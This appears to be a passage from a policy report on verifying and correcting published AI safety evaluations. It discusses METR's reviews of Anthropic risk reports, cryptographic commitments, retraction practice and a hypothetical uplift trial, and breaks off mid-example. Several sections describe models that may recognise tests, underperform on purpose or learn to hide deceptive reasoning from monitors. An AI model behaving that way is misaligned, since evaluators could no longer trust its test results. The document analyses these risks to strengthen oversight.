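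Developers know about gaps in their own checks that readers would not guess. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) describes two that Anthropic disclosed to it privately. Anthropic had scanned the environments in which it trained Claude Opus 4.6 for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them, so people gave those a basic review instead. Anthropic also said that its experiments on whether the model could finish a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. If developers described each problem in a sentence next to the result, every reader could make the same adjustment.

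Some conclusions depend more on an assumption than on test scores. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from GPT-5 because it believed the model's architecture and training incentives had not changed in any risk-critical way. If that belief were wrong, METR would have to reconsider its conclusion even if every test score were accurate. METR stated the assumption in its summary, where readers will find it.

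Developers are worst at saying what evidence would change their conclusions. METR complained in March that Anthropic had never indicated how often a model would have to misbehave, or in what way, before the company took it as a sign of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a developer can explain away each new incident as minor. The table of contents of Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview does list a section called "Observations that could change our risk assessment", which is the right kind of section to include.

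Merrow's label for its virus trial might read:

> This result is unverified. Merrow staff ran the trial in April on Merrow 4 with its safeguards switched off, and nobody outside Merrow has re-marked the plans. We conclude the model's help to novices is probably below our threshold. This assumes that 80 points is the right mark for a workable plan and that our volunteers resemble the people we are worried about. We would withdraw the conclusion if an independent biologist judged any of the 40 plans workable, or if a repeat of the trial gave a ratio above 2.0.

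The Tarn Institute has read the marking scheme, but it has not marked any plans, so the label is still accurate.

### Tests that do not answer the question

A safety test can be inconclusive for several reasons, and developers tend to describe all such results with the same reassuring phrase, that they "found no evidence" of danger. That phrase is informative only if the test could have detected the danger had it existed.

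A test can be inconclusive because the sample is too small or because the result depends on the analyst's judgement. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. When a result depends on such judgements, it is better to publish the figure under each reasonable choice than to pick one.

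The meaning of a saturated test depends on what it measures. If a model gets nearly every question right on a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer can't use the test to rule out danger, because the model may know far more than the test covers. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request on a test of safeguards, the result is reassuring within the test's limits, but it won't show whether the next model is better or worse.

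The hardest case is evaluation awareness, where a model may have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic reported that its assessment of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, and METR agreed. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, but METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain". The assessment relied on artificial scenarios and baited situations, and Anthropic had not studied in depth whether the model could tell them from real work. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

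Merrow could report the three outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Wording that misleads | Wording that informs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | "The trial did not show that Merrow 4 gives novices serious help." | "The trial did not settle whether Merrow 4 gives novices serious help. The interval for the ratio runs from 1.2 to 2.1, and our threshold is 2.0. We have acted as if the ratio were above it." |
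| Saturated | "Merrow 4 scored 97% on virology questions, in line with Merrow 3." | "Merrow 3 scored 96% and Merrow 4 scored 97%. The test is now too easy to tell them apart, so it cannot show how much more Merrow 4 knows." |
| Possibly recognised as a test | "Merrow 4 behaved safely in 99% of scenarios." | "Merrow 4 behaved safely in 990 of 1,000 scenarios. In 140 of the 1,000 it wrote that this might be a test, and it may have suspected so in others without writing it. It could behave worse in ordinary use." |

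Every sentence in the middle column is true.

### Sixteen employees and a "very low" risk

When models saturate evaluations, developers turn to softer evidence, which is why Anthropic's case about Opus 4.6 relied heavily on a small opinion survey of its own staff. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but objected that the survey was the main evidence that the model's abilities were limited. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

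In May METR examined another argument, which depended even more on a survey. Anthropic had claimed in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research in AI or other sciences. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were mostly saturated, so the company relied primarily on asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. It did not publish the questionnaire, but METR saw it privately.

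The answer options were the biggest problem. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Even if every employee had ticked it, the risk could still have been too high to call very low.

The survey's wording also favored reassuring answers. The title named the safety level that the survey would help to rule in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents initially gave answers more worrying than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but a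 company that questions only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring.

One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. The accurate summary was that fifteen employees put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR also doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their own work at all. In METR's randomised trial, described in its *Progress Report* (2025), experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. Here METR feared the opposite error, that employees would underestimate how much AI helps them, but the trial is still good evidence that people misjudge the effect.

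Anthropic's reasoning was also incomplete, because the company treated full automation as the danger. AI could still speed up research enormously if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR concluded that, on the evidence in the original report alone, it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Details that Anthropic shared privately also helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

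So Anthropic was probably right, but for reasons it didn't have in February. Public use provides reassurance only after the developer has taken the risk, and it provides none for a model that stays in-house, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A better survey would have taken little effort. METR suggested a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for "very unlikely (<1%)" or a blank where employees could write any percentage.

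### METR's assurance checklist

An evaluator that can't inspect something can at least ask the developer to commit to an answer about it. METR did this in 2025 with an assurance checklist, which listed assumptions that its conclusions depended on. It used the checklist for OpenAI's GPT-5, then a similar one for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage.

The version for Anthropic, which METR published, covers reasons a model might score low without being weak or harmless. The developer must say whether it trained the model in a way that would quietly suppress a dangerous ability, and whether anyone saw the model underperform on purpose during training. Several items concern the model's written reasoning, which evaluators read for signs of deception. If the developer has penalised the model for writing about deception, the absence of such signs may mean only that the model has learned not to write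 about it. The developer must also say whether METR had the same tools and access that made the model perform best inside the company, and whether METR lacked any information a researcher would consider essential. For each item, the developer says whether it can confirm the assumption and briefly explains.

METR said that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the GPT-5 results were not misleading. That seems reasonable, because someone at the company has to find out the facts to write a specific answer, and such an answer is harder to fudge than a general assurance.

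A developer can give a wrong answer without lying, because in a large organisation the team that fills in the form may not be the one that ran the training. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A direct check of the training records would have caught the mistake whether or not METR had asked again. It would also catch a deliberate lie, which a questionnaire can't.

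To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview provides some evidence, but it would not have hindered a developer that meant to deceive.

METR could publish its questions to Anthropic but not the answers, so readers don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed, qualified or declined to confirm. A former employee who knows that an answer is wrong can't correct it without seeing it. Researchers also can't compare the answers for one model with those for the next, although a change from "confirmed" to "cannot confirm" might be the most important finding in the review. Some explanations would reveal trade secrets, but developers should at least publish whether each answer was "confirmed",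 "not confirmed" or "declined to say publicly", which would reveal very little.

### Committing to a file without publishing it

A developer can also make it impossible to change its story later. It does this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that altering one comma produces a completely different string. Merrow could use one to show that it wrote its marking scheme before it saw any of the volunteers' plans:

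1. Before the trial, Merrow joins the marking scheme, m, to a long random string, r, and computes the hash, h = H(m, r).
2. It publishes h somewhere it cannot backdate, and keeps m and r secret.
3. Later it reveals m and r, either to everyone or only to the Tarn Institute.
4. Whoever receives them computes H(m, r) and compares the answer with the published h.

A simplified version can be worked out on a pocket calculator. Suppose that Merrow commits only to the mark for a workable plan, 80, and picks the random digits 731. It joins them to make 80,731. As its hash function, it squares this number and divides by 9,973, then publishes the remainder, 9,212. After the trial, Merrow reveals 80 and 731, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If Merrow had first set the mark at 65 and used the same digits, it would have published 1,463, and its later claim of 80 would fail the check.

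The random digits keep readers from finding the mark by guessing. Without them, Merrow would have published 6,400, the square of 80, and a reader could have squared each mark from 0 to 100 until one matched.

The toy function is easy to cheat, because 65 followed by the digits 7271 also gives 9,212. If Merrow could choose the length of its random string afterwards, it could claim either mark. Real hash functions are built to prevent this. SHA-3-512, for example, has 2⁵¹² possible outputs, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

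A matching hash proves that the file existed when Merrow published the hash and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the contents are true, since invented data can be hashed as easily as real data, or that the file is the only one. Merrow could commit to one scheme with a mark of 65 and another with a mark of 80, then reveal whichever suited it. To prevent this, Merrow would have to keep a public list of all its commitments and account for every one.

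Cryptographic commitments would suit redacted safety reports well. California requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but it has no obvious way to check that the copy it eventually receives is the original. A developer could make this possible by printing a hash of the full text on the first page of the redacted version, which would take a few minutes and reveal none of the redacted text.

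Anthropic already uses commitments for unpatched software flaws, which are too dangerous to describe in public. When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic published hashes of the details of many such flaws and promised to reveal those details once the flaws were fixed. It later moved to a running ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details, and the company never removes a hash. It may later mark a revealed finding as withdrawn or duplicate, with the date.

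Anthropic (2026) gives counts alongside the ledger. As of 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of the affected software, and 629 of them (about 12%) had a patch. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% as valid. However, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers, and it warns that these may contain false positives.

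VulnCheck, a security company, checked the ledger soon after it opened and found that it omitted the one flaw with a public identifier in Anthropic's first report on the project. The omission may be innocent, since a flaw that is already public needs no commitment, but it means readers can't treat the ledger as a complete list. Anthropic had also left the hashes for ten findings unopened past its own 90-day disclosure deadline. In a later analysis, VulnCheck counted 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A hash can show that Anthropic had the details by a certain date, but not that it found the flaw first or that its report was useful.

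In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that the company was refusing to release details and simply saying "trust us". The ledger partly answers his complaint because it lets people later check a claim they otherwise never could, provided that Anthropic reveals the material it hashed.

### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

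Two more ambitious techniques would let outsiders confirm a score without seeing the model. Both work best on a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark.

The more practical method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions, and neither sees the other's files. The chip hashes the program it is about to run, runs the test, and signs the hash and the score with a key built in by the manufacturer. Anyone can then use the signature to check that this program, run on this model, produced this score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for safety benchmarks, which the team tried on Meta's open model Llama 3.1.

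Running a model in an enclave slows it only slightly. Chrapek and colleagues, in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. Security is a bigger worry. In October 2025 a team led from Georgia Tech and Purdue described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract the signing keys. Someone with those keys can forge a result. The attacker has to be able to open up the server, and a developer testing a model on its own premises can do that. The test should therefore run in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

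A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, runs the test, and produces a mathematical proof that those weights give the stated score. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the weights. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. A 2025 system called zkGPT took less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. At zkLLM's speed, proving the answers to the 322 virology questions that OpenAI put to Astra would take more than three days, and Astra is presumably much larger. Proving the work of an agent that spends hours on one task would be harder still.

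Even a perfect proof would show only that the calculation was correct. It wouldn't show that the questions were good, that the developer tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, or that customers use the weights that were tested. Neither technique could help verify Merrow's trial, in which forty people wrote plans and biologists marked them.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

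On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement about results that almost nobody can check. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

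The companies said that they were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Without saying so, they also left out which algorithms are weak, how much easier an attack has become, which models found the weaknesses, and whether both companies found the same one. The only outside reader they named was the US government, which they said they had consulted closely on what to disclose and when. They gave no date or event that would prompt them to disclose more.

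Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, a full attack of this kind is extremely easy to verify, because the researchers can share the code and anyone can watch it recover keys. Anthropic's other result that month, a faster attack on a reduced version of the common cipher AES, was harder to confirm. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts must agree that the theorem correctly expresses the intended claim.

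In November Anthropic used a different approach for its work on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts that the company privately showed the findings to several cryptographers before publishing them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group then released its own analysis, which found no practical break in the standards. The public has neither code nor a panel's analysis for the December weaknesses.

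The company could demonstrate a break without revealing its method by returning the key to a lock that an outsider created. But the demonstration would show which algorithm was weak. It would also be impossible if the discovery makes an attack easier but still not feasible, as the phrase "not an immediate threat" may imply.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the discovery two days before the companies spoke. The US agencies had announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice work. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the discovery concerned other algorithms,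 was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research, and was new and valid. He declined to name the algorithms or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

Whitehouse's statement was useful because a named official of a second government had put his reputation behind a specific claim, which is close to an attestation. But he said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he is not reported as saying that British mathematicians had reproduced it. The two governments' agreement could therefore rest on a single check. The American partner also isn't neutral, since the National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes as well as protecting them. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their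 cryptography research.

The reassurances also differ in ways that outsiders can't interpret. The US agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread" threat, which doesn't exclude an immediate but narrow one. The companies ruled out an immediate threat "to the public". Whitehouse said flatly that there was none. The NSA, however, called the threat "significant", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

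The parties' actions are more informative, because they take effort. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, so they evidently take the weaknesses seriously. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* quotes Whitehouse as saying that the timetable was "sufficient", but that organisations that could move faster should.

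A refusal to name the affected algorithms works only if everyone who knows them refuses in the same way. In this case, other people soon commented publicly on what was affected. Gongora's *Digital security* reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. When someone on X asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." Readers cannot tell whether he was giving cautious advice or revealing the secret.

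The companies could have told the public more without helping an attacker. They could have named whoever checked the mathematics and promised to publish once a stated share of critical systems had switched. They could also have released a hash of each finding, as Anthropic does for software flaws. When the papers appear, readers would then at least be able to confirm that the text existed on 5 December 2026 and that nobody had changed it since.

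## Correcting published results and warning that they are in doubt

A hash can show that nobody has altered a document, but a document may need to be altered if a result turns out to be wrong, or if someone finds good reason to doubt it months after publication. AI companies have no shared procedure for either case. Academic journals do, and American securities law has a blunter one for company accounts. Both address a problem that also arises with safety evaluations, where people keep acting on a result while its publisher is still working out whether it is true.

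### Corrections and retractions in journals

Journals use three kinds of notice. A correction fixes an error in a paper, the rest of which remains valid. An expression of concern warns readers that a paper may be unreliable while the editor investigates. A retraction means readers should stop relying on the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, revised its rules on retraction in September 2025 and published separate guidance on expressions of concern. According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), retractions are meant to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". An honest mistake is reason enough to retract a paper if it makes the findings unreliable.

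Whether to correct or retract a paper depends mainly on how much of it is still reliable. In Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*, Kristin Inman, who handles publication ethics at the American Physiological Society, turns COPE's guidance into a flow chart. She reserves corrections for small errors that leave the conclusions intact and involve no misconduct.

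| Notice | What triggers it | Who issues it | What it should contain | How it connects to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | An error that leaves the main conclusions standing | The journal, usually with the authors | The error, the new text and the date | Links in both directions |
| Expression of concern | Credible and substantial doubts that the editor cannot yet settle | The editor | The concern, and whether the editor will follow it up | Prominent links in both directions; the paper's title stays the same |
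| Retraction | Clear evidence that readers cannot rely on the findings | The editor, with the publisher's support | The reason, and a full reference to the paper | Links in both directions, "RETRACTED:" before the title, and a dated watermark or header |

Asking whether the conclusions still hold works for a paper with one main finding. But a risk report makes dozens of separate claims, and an error can overturn one without affecting the others. A developer should therefore name each claim it is changing and decide which notice each one needs. Journals offer a precedent in the partial retraction, which withdraws one part of a paper.

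The rules on linking come from *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from NISO, an American standards body for publishers and libraries. It does not cover corrections, but it suggests that the same minimum information may suit them. The notice and the paper have to link to each other because readers seldom start from the notice. Someone who finds a paper through a search engine opens the PDF, so the warning has to be there too. The notice should be free to read even if the paper is behind a paywall.

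NISO also asks publishers to notify, where feasible, the people responsible for works that rely heavily on a retracted paper. Safety evaluations can also rely on earlier results. Anthropic reused Opus 4's uplift result when it assessed Opus 4.6, so an error in that trial would call for notices on the documents for both models. *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), warns that after one fraudulent paper nobody can assume that the author's earlier work is valid. In AI, the reason to doubt other results would usually be shared software. If a grading program miscounts refusals on one test, the developer should check every other test it graded.

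In rare cases a publisher may remove a paper's entire text, for instance because a court orders it or because the text endangers public health. The title, the authors' names and the reason for the removal stay online on what NISO calls a "tombstone" page. A developer that found a dangerous protocol in a published system card could similarly remove the passage and leave a notice telling readers that it was removed and why.

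Under COPE's rules, the editor makes the final decision about retraction and the publisher only assists, which limits the influence of business interests. This is hard to apply to AI developers because they have no editor. The company that ran the test also published the result and would suffer from withdrawing it. The nearest substitute for an editor is an outside evaluator with the right to publish its own warning.

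### Expressions of concern

COPE recommends an expression of concern when doubts are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but the editor does not know enough to choose between a correction and a retraction. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* adds that COPE recommends one when a credible concern is likely to take several months to settle.

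Editors can be in this position for different reasons. The evidence may be inconclusive, perhaps because the original data no longer exist. A university may still be investigating, or may have refused to investigate. Investigators may have reached a finding they cannot release. NISO notes that a publisher may need an institution's consent before it mentions a finding of misconduct. It also warns that if a notice gives no reason, people may take that as a sign that there was no misconduct.

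Interim warnings matter because retractions are slow. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (February 2026) gives retraction lags for several large publishers, including medians of 758 days at Taylor & Francis and 1,568 days, more than four years, at PLoS. Part of that time presumably passed before anyone complained, and no interim notice could have shortened that part.

COPE says that uncooperative authors and unfinished university investigations should not delay a retraction, but it sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher at the University of Auckland whose complaints have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision to retract. At present it can take many months. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the guidance gives no time frame because the time needed to decide varies so much. That is a fair reason not to set a deadline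 for deciding, but Grey was asking for a deadline for publishing the notice once the editor has decided.

According to NISO, an expression of concern can end in four ways. The journal may retract the paper, correct it, find that the notice was mistaken or out of date, or leave the notice in place permanently because nobody can resolve the question. Retraction Watch's *Stuck in limbo* gives figures from Hilda Bastian, who co-wrote a study of these notices. By December 2016, journals had retracted 25% of the papers involved, 92% of them within two years of the notice and the rest within three. The team looked more closely at notices issued between August 2014 and August 2016 and found that 29% had led to a retraction and 31% were still unresolved, although many of these notices were recent. Some journals had closed a case without settling it.

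A later study suggests that the problem persists. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* found that only 22.7% of expressions of concern involving a conflict of interest were followed by a retraction. The researchers could not tell what happened in the other cases, and presumably an ordinary reader could not either.

These figures support the old objection that an expression of concern can damage a reputation without ever leading to a finding. An author with a permanent expression of concern has little to dispute, unlike one whose paper is retracted for stated reasons, and colleagues may assume the worst. The objection is weaker when a developer warns readers about its own test, since the developer controls the investigation and can end the uncertainty by finishing it. It is stronger when an outside evaluator issues the warning, or when readers can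 identify an employee or supplier from it. In every case, whoever issues the notice should say when the next update will come, and publish that update even if there is nothing new to report.

Notices may do little to stop researchers from citing doubtful papers. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes a preprint about 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Grey and three colleagues had reported problems with all of them in 2019. Journals retracted 23, put expressions of concern on 38 and other notices on 41, and took no visible action on the remaining 70. Citations rose and fell in much the same way in every group, and the team found little evidence that any kind of notice affected them.

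The team blames delay, because the notices came on average five years after publication, when other researchers had already built on the trials. Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, doubts that one author's papers are typical. If the team is right, though, delay matters a good deal for AI, because people use a system card mostly in the months around a model's release. A warning that took even one year would reach them after they had made most of their decisions. But a developer knows who many of them are, including its business customers and regulators, and can write to them directly.

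### What MIT could say about a paper it could not discuss

In November 2024 a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review. The paper, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. It quickly became part of the debate about AI's effect on science.

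MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* on 16 May 2025, after a confidential internal review of a student's paper. Student privacy laws and MIT's own policy prohibited it from disclosing the outcome, so it instead told readers that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. MIT understood the rules of the site hosting the paper to let only authors withdraw their work. It had directed the student to withdraw the paper, and when the student did not, it asked the site to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted the journal that was considering the paper.

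Readers could conclude that the doubt covered the data as well as the analysis, so redoing the statistics could not rescue the paper. The word "provenance" meant that even the source of the data was in question. Two well-known MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, made the same declaration under their own names and said that they had reported their concerns to the university. They also asked readers to stop relying on the findings in academic or public discussion.

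MIT referred to "the effects of misconduct" but did not say whether the student had invented the data, altered real data or done something else. The paper's withdrawal did not show that AI tools fail to help scientists, because withdrawing a paper with untrustworthy data leaves its question as open as it was before. MIT also mentioned that the author was no longer at the university, which invited readers to guess at the outcome it was not allowed to disclose. A notice about a result would do better to omit such details.

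MIT began its review in early February and published its declaration more than three months later. A short expression of concern in February would have protected readers sooner. But it would also have cast public suspicion on a student before anyone had finished examining the evidence, which is the strongest form of the objection to such notices.

A developer can use MIT's wording when it has to keep its reasons private. Suppose one of the biologists who scored plans for an uplift trial made up some of the scores, and the developer learns this from a confidential personnel complaint. It cannot discuss the biologist, but it can say that it has no confidence in a particular set of scores, list the results that used them, and withdraw the conclusions that depended on those results.

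### Accounts that investors should no longer rely on

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must file a notice called Form 8-K, generally within four business days, when certain important things happen. Item 4.02 of the form applies when a company concludes that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has issued because they contain an error. The company must identify the accounts, give the date it reached that conclusion, and describe the facts as far as it knows them, but it does not need to have the correct figures yet.

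Suppose a company discovers in March that a subsidiary recorded some of last year's sales twice. It may need months to find out how many. Under Item 4.02, it must tell investors within days of deciding that last year's accounts are unreliable, but it can publish corrected accounts later, when they are ready. Investors then know not to rely on last year's reported profit while they wait for the correct figure.

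The company cannot give this warning only in its next quarterly report, according to guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that PwC reproduces. The company must also file a notice if an auditor tells it that investors should no longer rely on a past audit report. The SEC staff does not ask for a second notice if the company has already filed one about the same error.

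The weak point is that the company judges how serious its own error is. Audit Analytics' *2019 Financial Restatements* (2020) uses the term "reissuance restatement" when an error is serious enough that the company must reissue its old accounts, which also requires an Item 4.02 notice. A company can fix a lesser error without this notice by changing last year's figures in this year's accounts. Chung and Cohen (2019), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that there are no clear guidelines for telling the two apart. This has raised concerns that companies use the less visible method to correct serious errors, a practice the article's title calls "stealth restatements".

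AI developers could adopt the rule almost unchanged. A developer that concluded a published safety result was unreliable would have four working days to say so in a separate notice. It would have to define in advance what counts as a serious error, to avoid the same loophole. The definition should include any error that moves a score across a threshold, changes a risk rating, or removes the basis for a decision to release a model.

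### Anthropic's revised rating

Anthropic corrected one of its published risk ratings in August 2026. The error concerned workers at outside vendors who talk to Claude to provide feedback on its answers. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons questions in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms.

The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the conversations never reached the people who would normally review them. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers. Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about.

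To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. This is reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous questions, because staff read only transcripts it had flagged.

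In its February report, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the risk in February had been low rather than very low. Raising the rating was right even though the search found no harm, because the rating was supposed to describe how exposed the company was at the time, and in February nobody was watching those 133 million exchanges.

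A second failure on the same platforms makes the higher rating more plausible. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to reach models they were not supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. So some contractors did abuse their access, although nothing suggests that they wanted a weapon.

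The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low, and most news coverage led with that. Anthropic raised it because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain, not to correct an error, and it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted all of those arguments. He noted that the company had missed its models' unintended internet access until it went back through old test runs. A developer that changes a rating should say whether the old one was wrong when it was published or whether circumstances have changed since, because only an original error casts doubt on its other old ratings. Anthropic acknowledged this kind of doubt in the case of the filters, saying the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

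As a correction, Anthropic's account is good on substance. It gives the old rating, the new one, the cause and the size of the gap. Its timing is weaker, because the filters were back on in April and the report came out on 14 August. If the report was the first public notice, readers relied on a doubtful rating for about four months. Anthropic needed time to search the transcripts, but an expression of concern in April would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker, since the gap had already closed.

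The original report should also point to the correction, and one line on the cover would be enough. Anthropic's servers host a copy of the February report that gives the old rating in its summary table and doesn't mention the revision in its opening pages. Anyone who finds that copy through a search will get the wrong rating.

Anthropic could also have said which decisions had relied on the February rating. The February report concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop and release models outweighed the downsides, partly because the risk in each category was low. That argument required only a "low" rating, so it probably still holds after the correction, but readers should not have to work this out. Anthropic could usefully do the same for METR's later finding that the August report understated how fast AI was accelerating research.

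### Two versions of one review

A correction can leave an outside evaluator's review out of date. METR faced this problem with its review of the section on automated research in the February report, where Anthropic had counted an employee's missing answer as a "no". METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the updated one covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends that readers use the original, and each version has an appendix on how the two differ.

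This is better than replacing the first review. If METR had kept only the updated version, readers would no longer see Anthropic's mistakes or the evidence that outside review had caught them. Comparing the two reviews also shows that the expected changes achieved little on the main point, because METR still wrote in the updated one that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Awkwardly, the updated review describes text that Anthropic had not yet published. METR cautioned that the final wording might differ, and promised another review if the differences affected its opinion.

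Readers of a system card may not notice that it has changed, because they may have no earlier version to compare it with. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the system card at first said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. OpenAI removed the sentence within hours. TechCrunch noticed and linked to the old version, but someone who first opened the card that evening would have had no reason to suspect a change. OpenAI may only have been fixing a badly chosen phrase, but much of AI safety policy applies specifically to "frontier" models, so a reader could reasonably have thought the sentence important.

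Journals also sometimes correct papers without saying so. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* describes a case in which a journal replaced a problematic image without notice. It published a notice months later, after the researchers had complained to the publisher.

A changelog, meaning a dated list of changes at the front of a document, would prevent most of this. It should give the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each substantive change, while spelling corrections can share a line. The developer should also keep every earlier version online and publish a hash of each version on the day it is released.

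### Merrow finds a fault in its trial

Merrow publishes the Merrow 4 system card on 3 June. In Section 4, Merrow reports the virus trial's ratio of 1.6 and concludes that the model's help is probably below the threshold of 2.0. On 20 June, Merrow relies on that conclusion to let 31 university laboratories use the model without the biology filter.

On 8 September an engineer looking through old logs sees that the filter blocked several questions during the trial, when it should have been off. The blocked questions come from two laptops. Merrow has not yet checked the other eighteen in the group that used the model, and the logs are in an archive that will take weeks to search. Three days later it publishes this:

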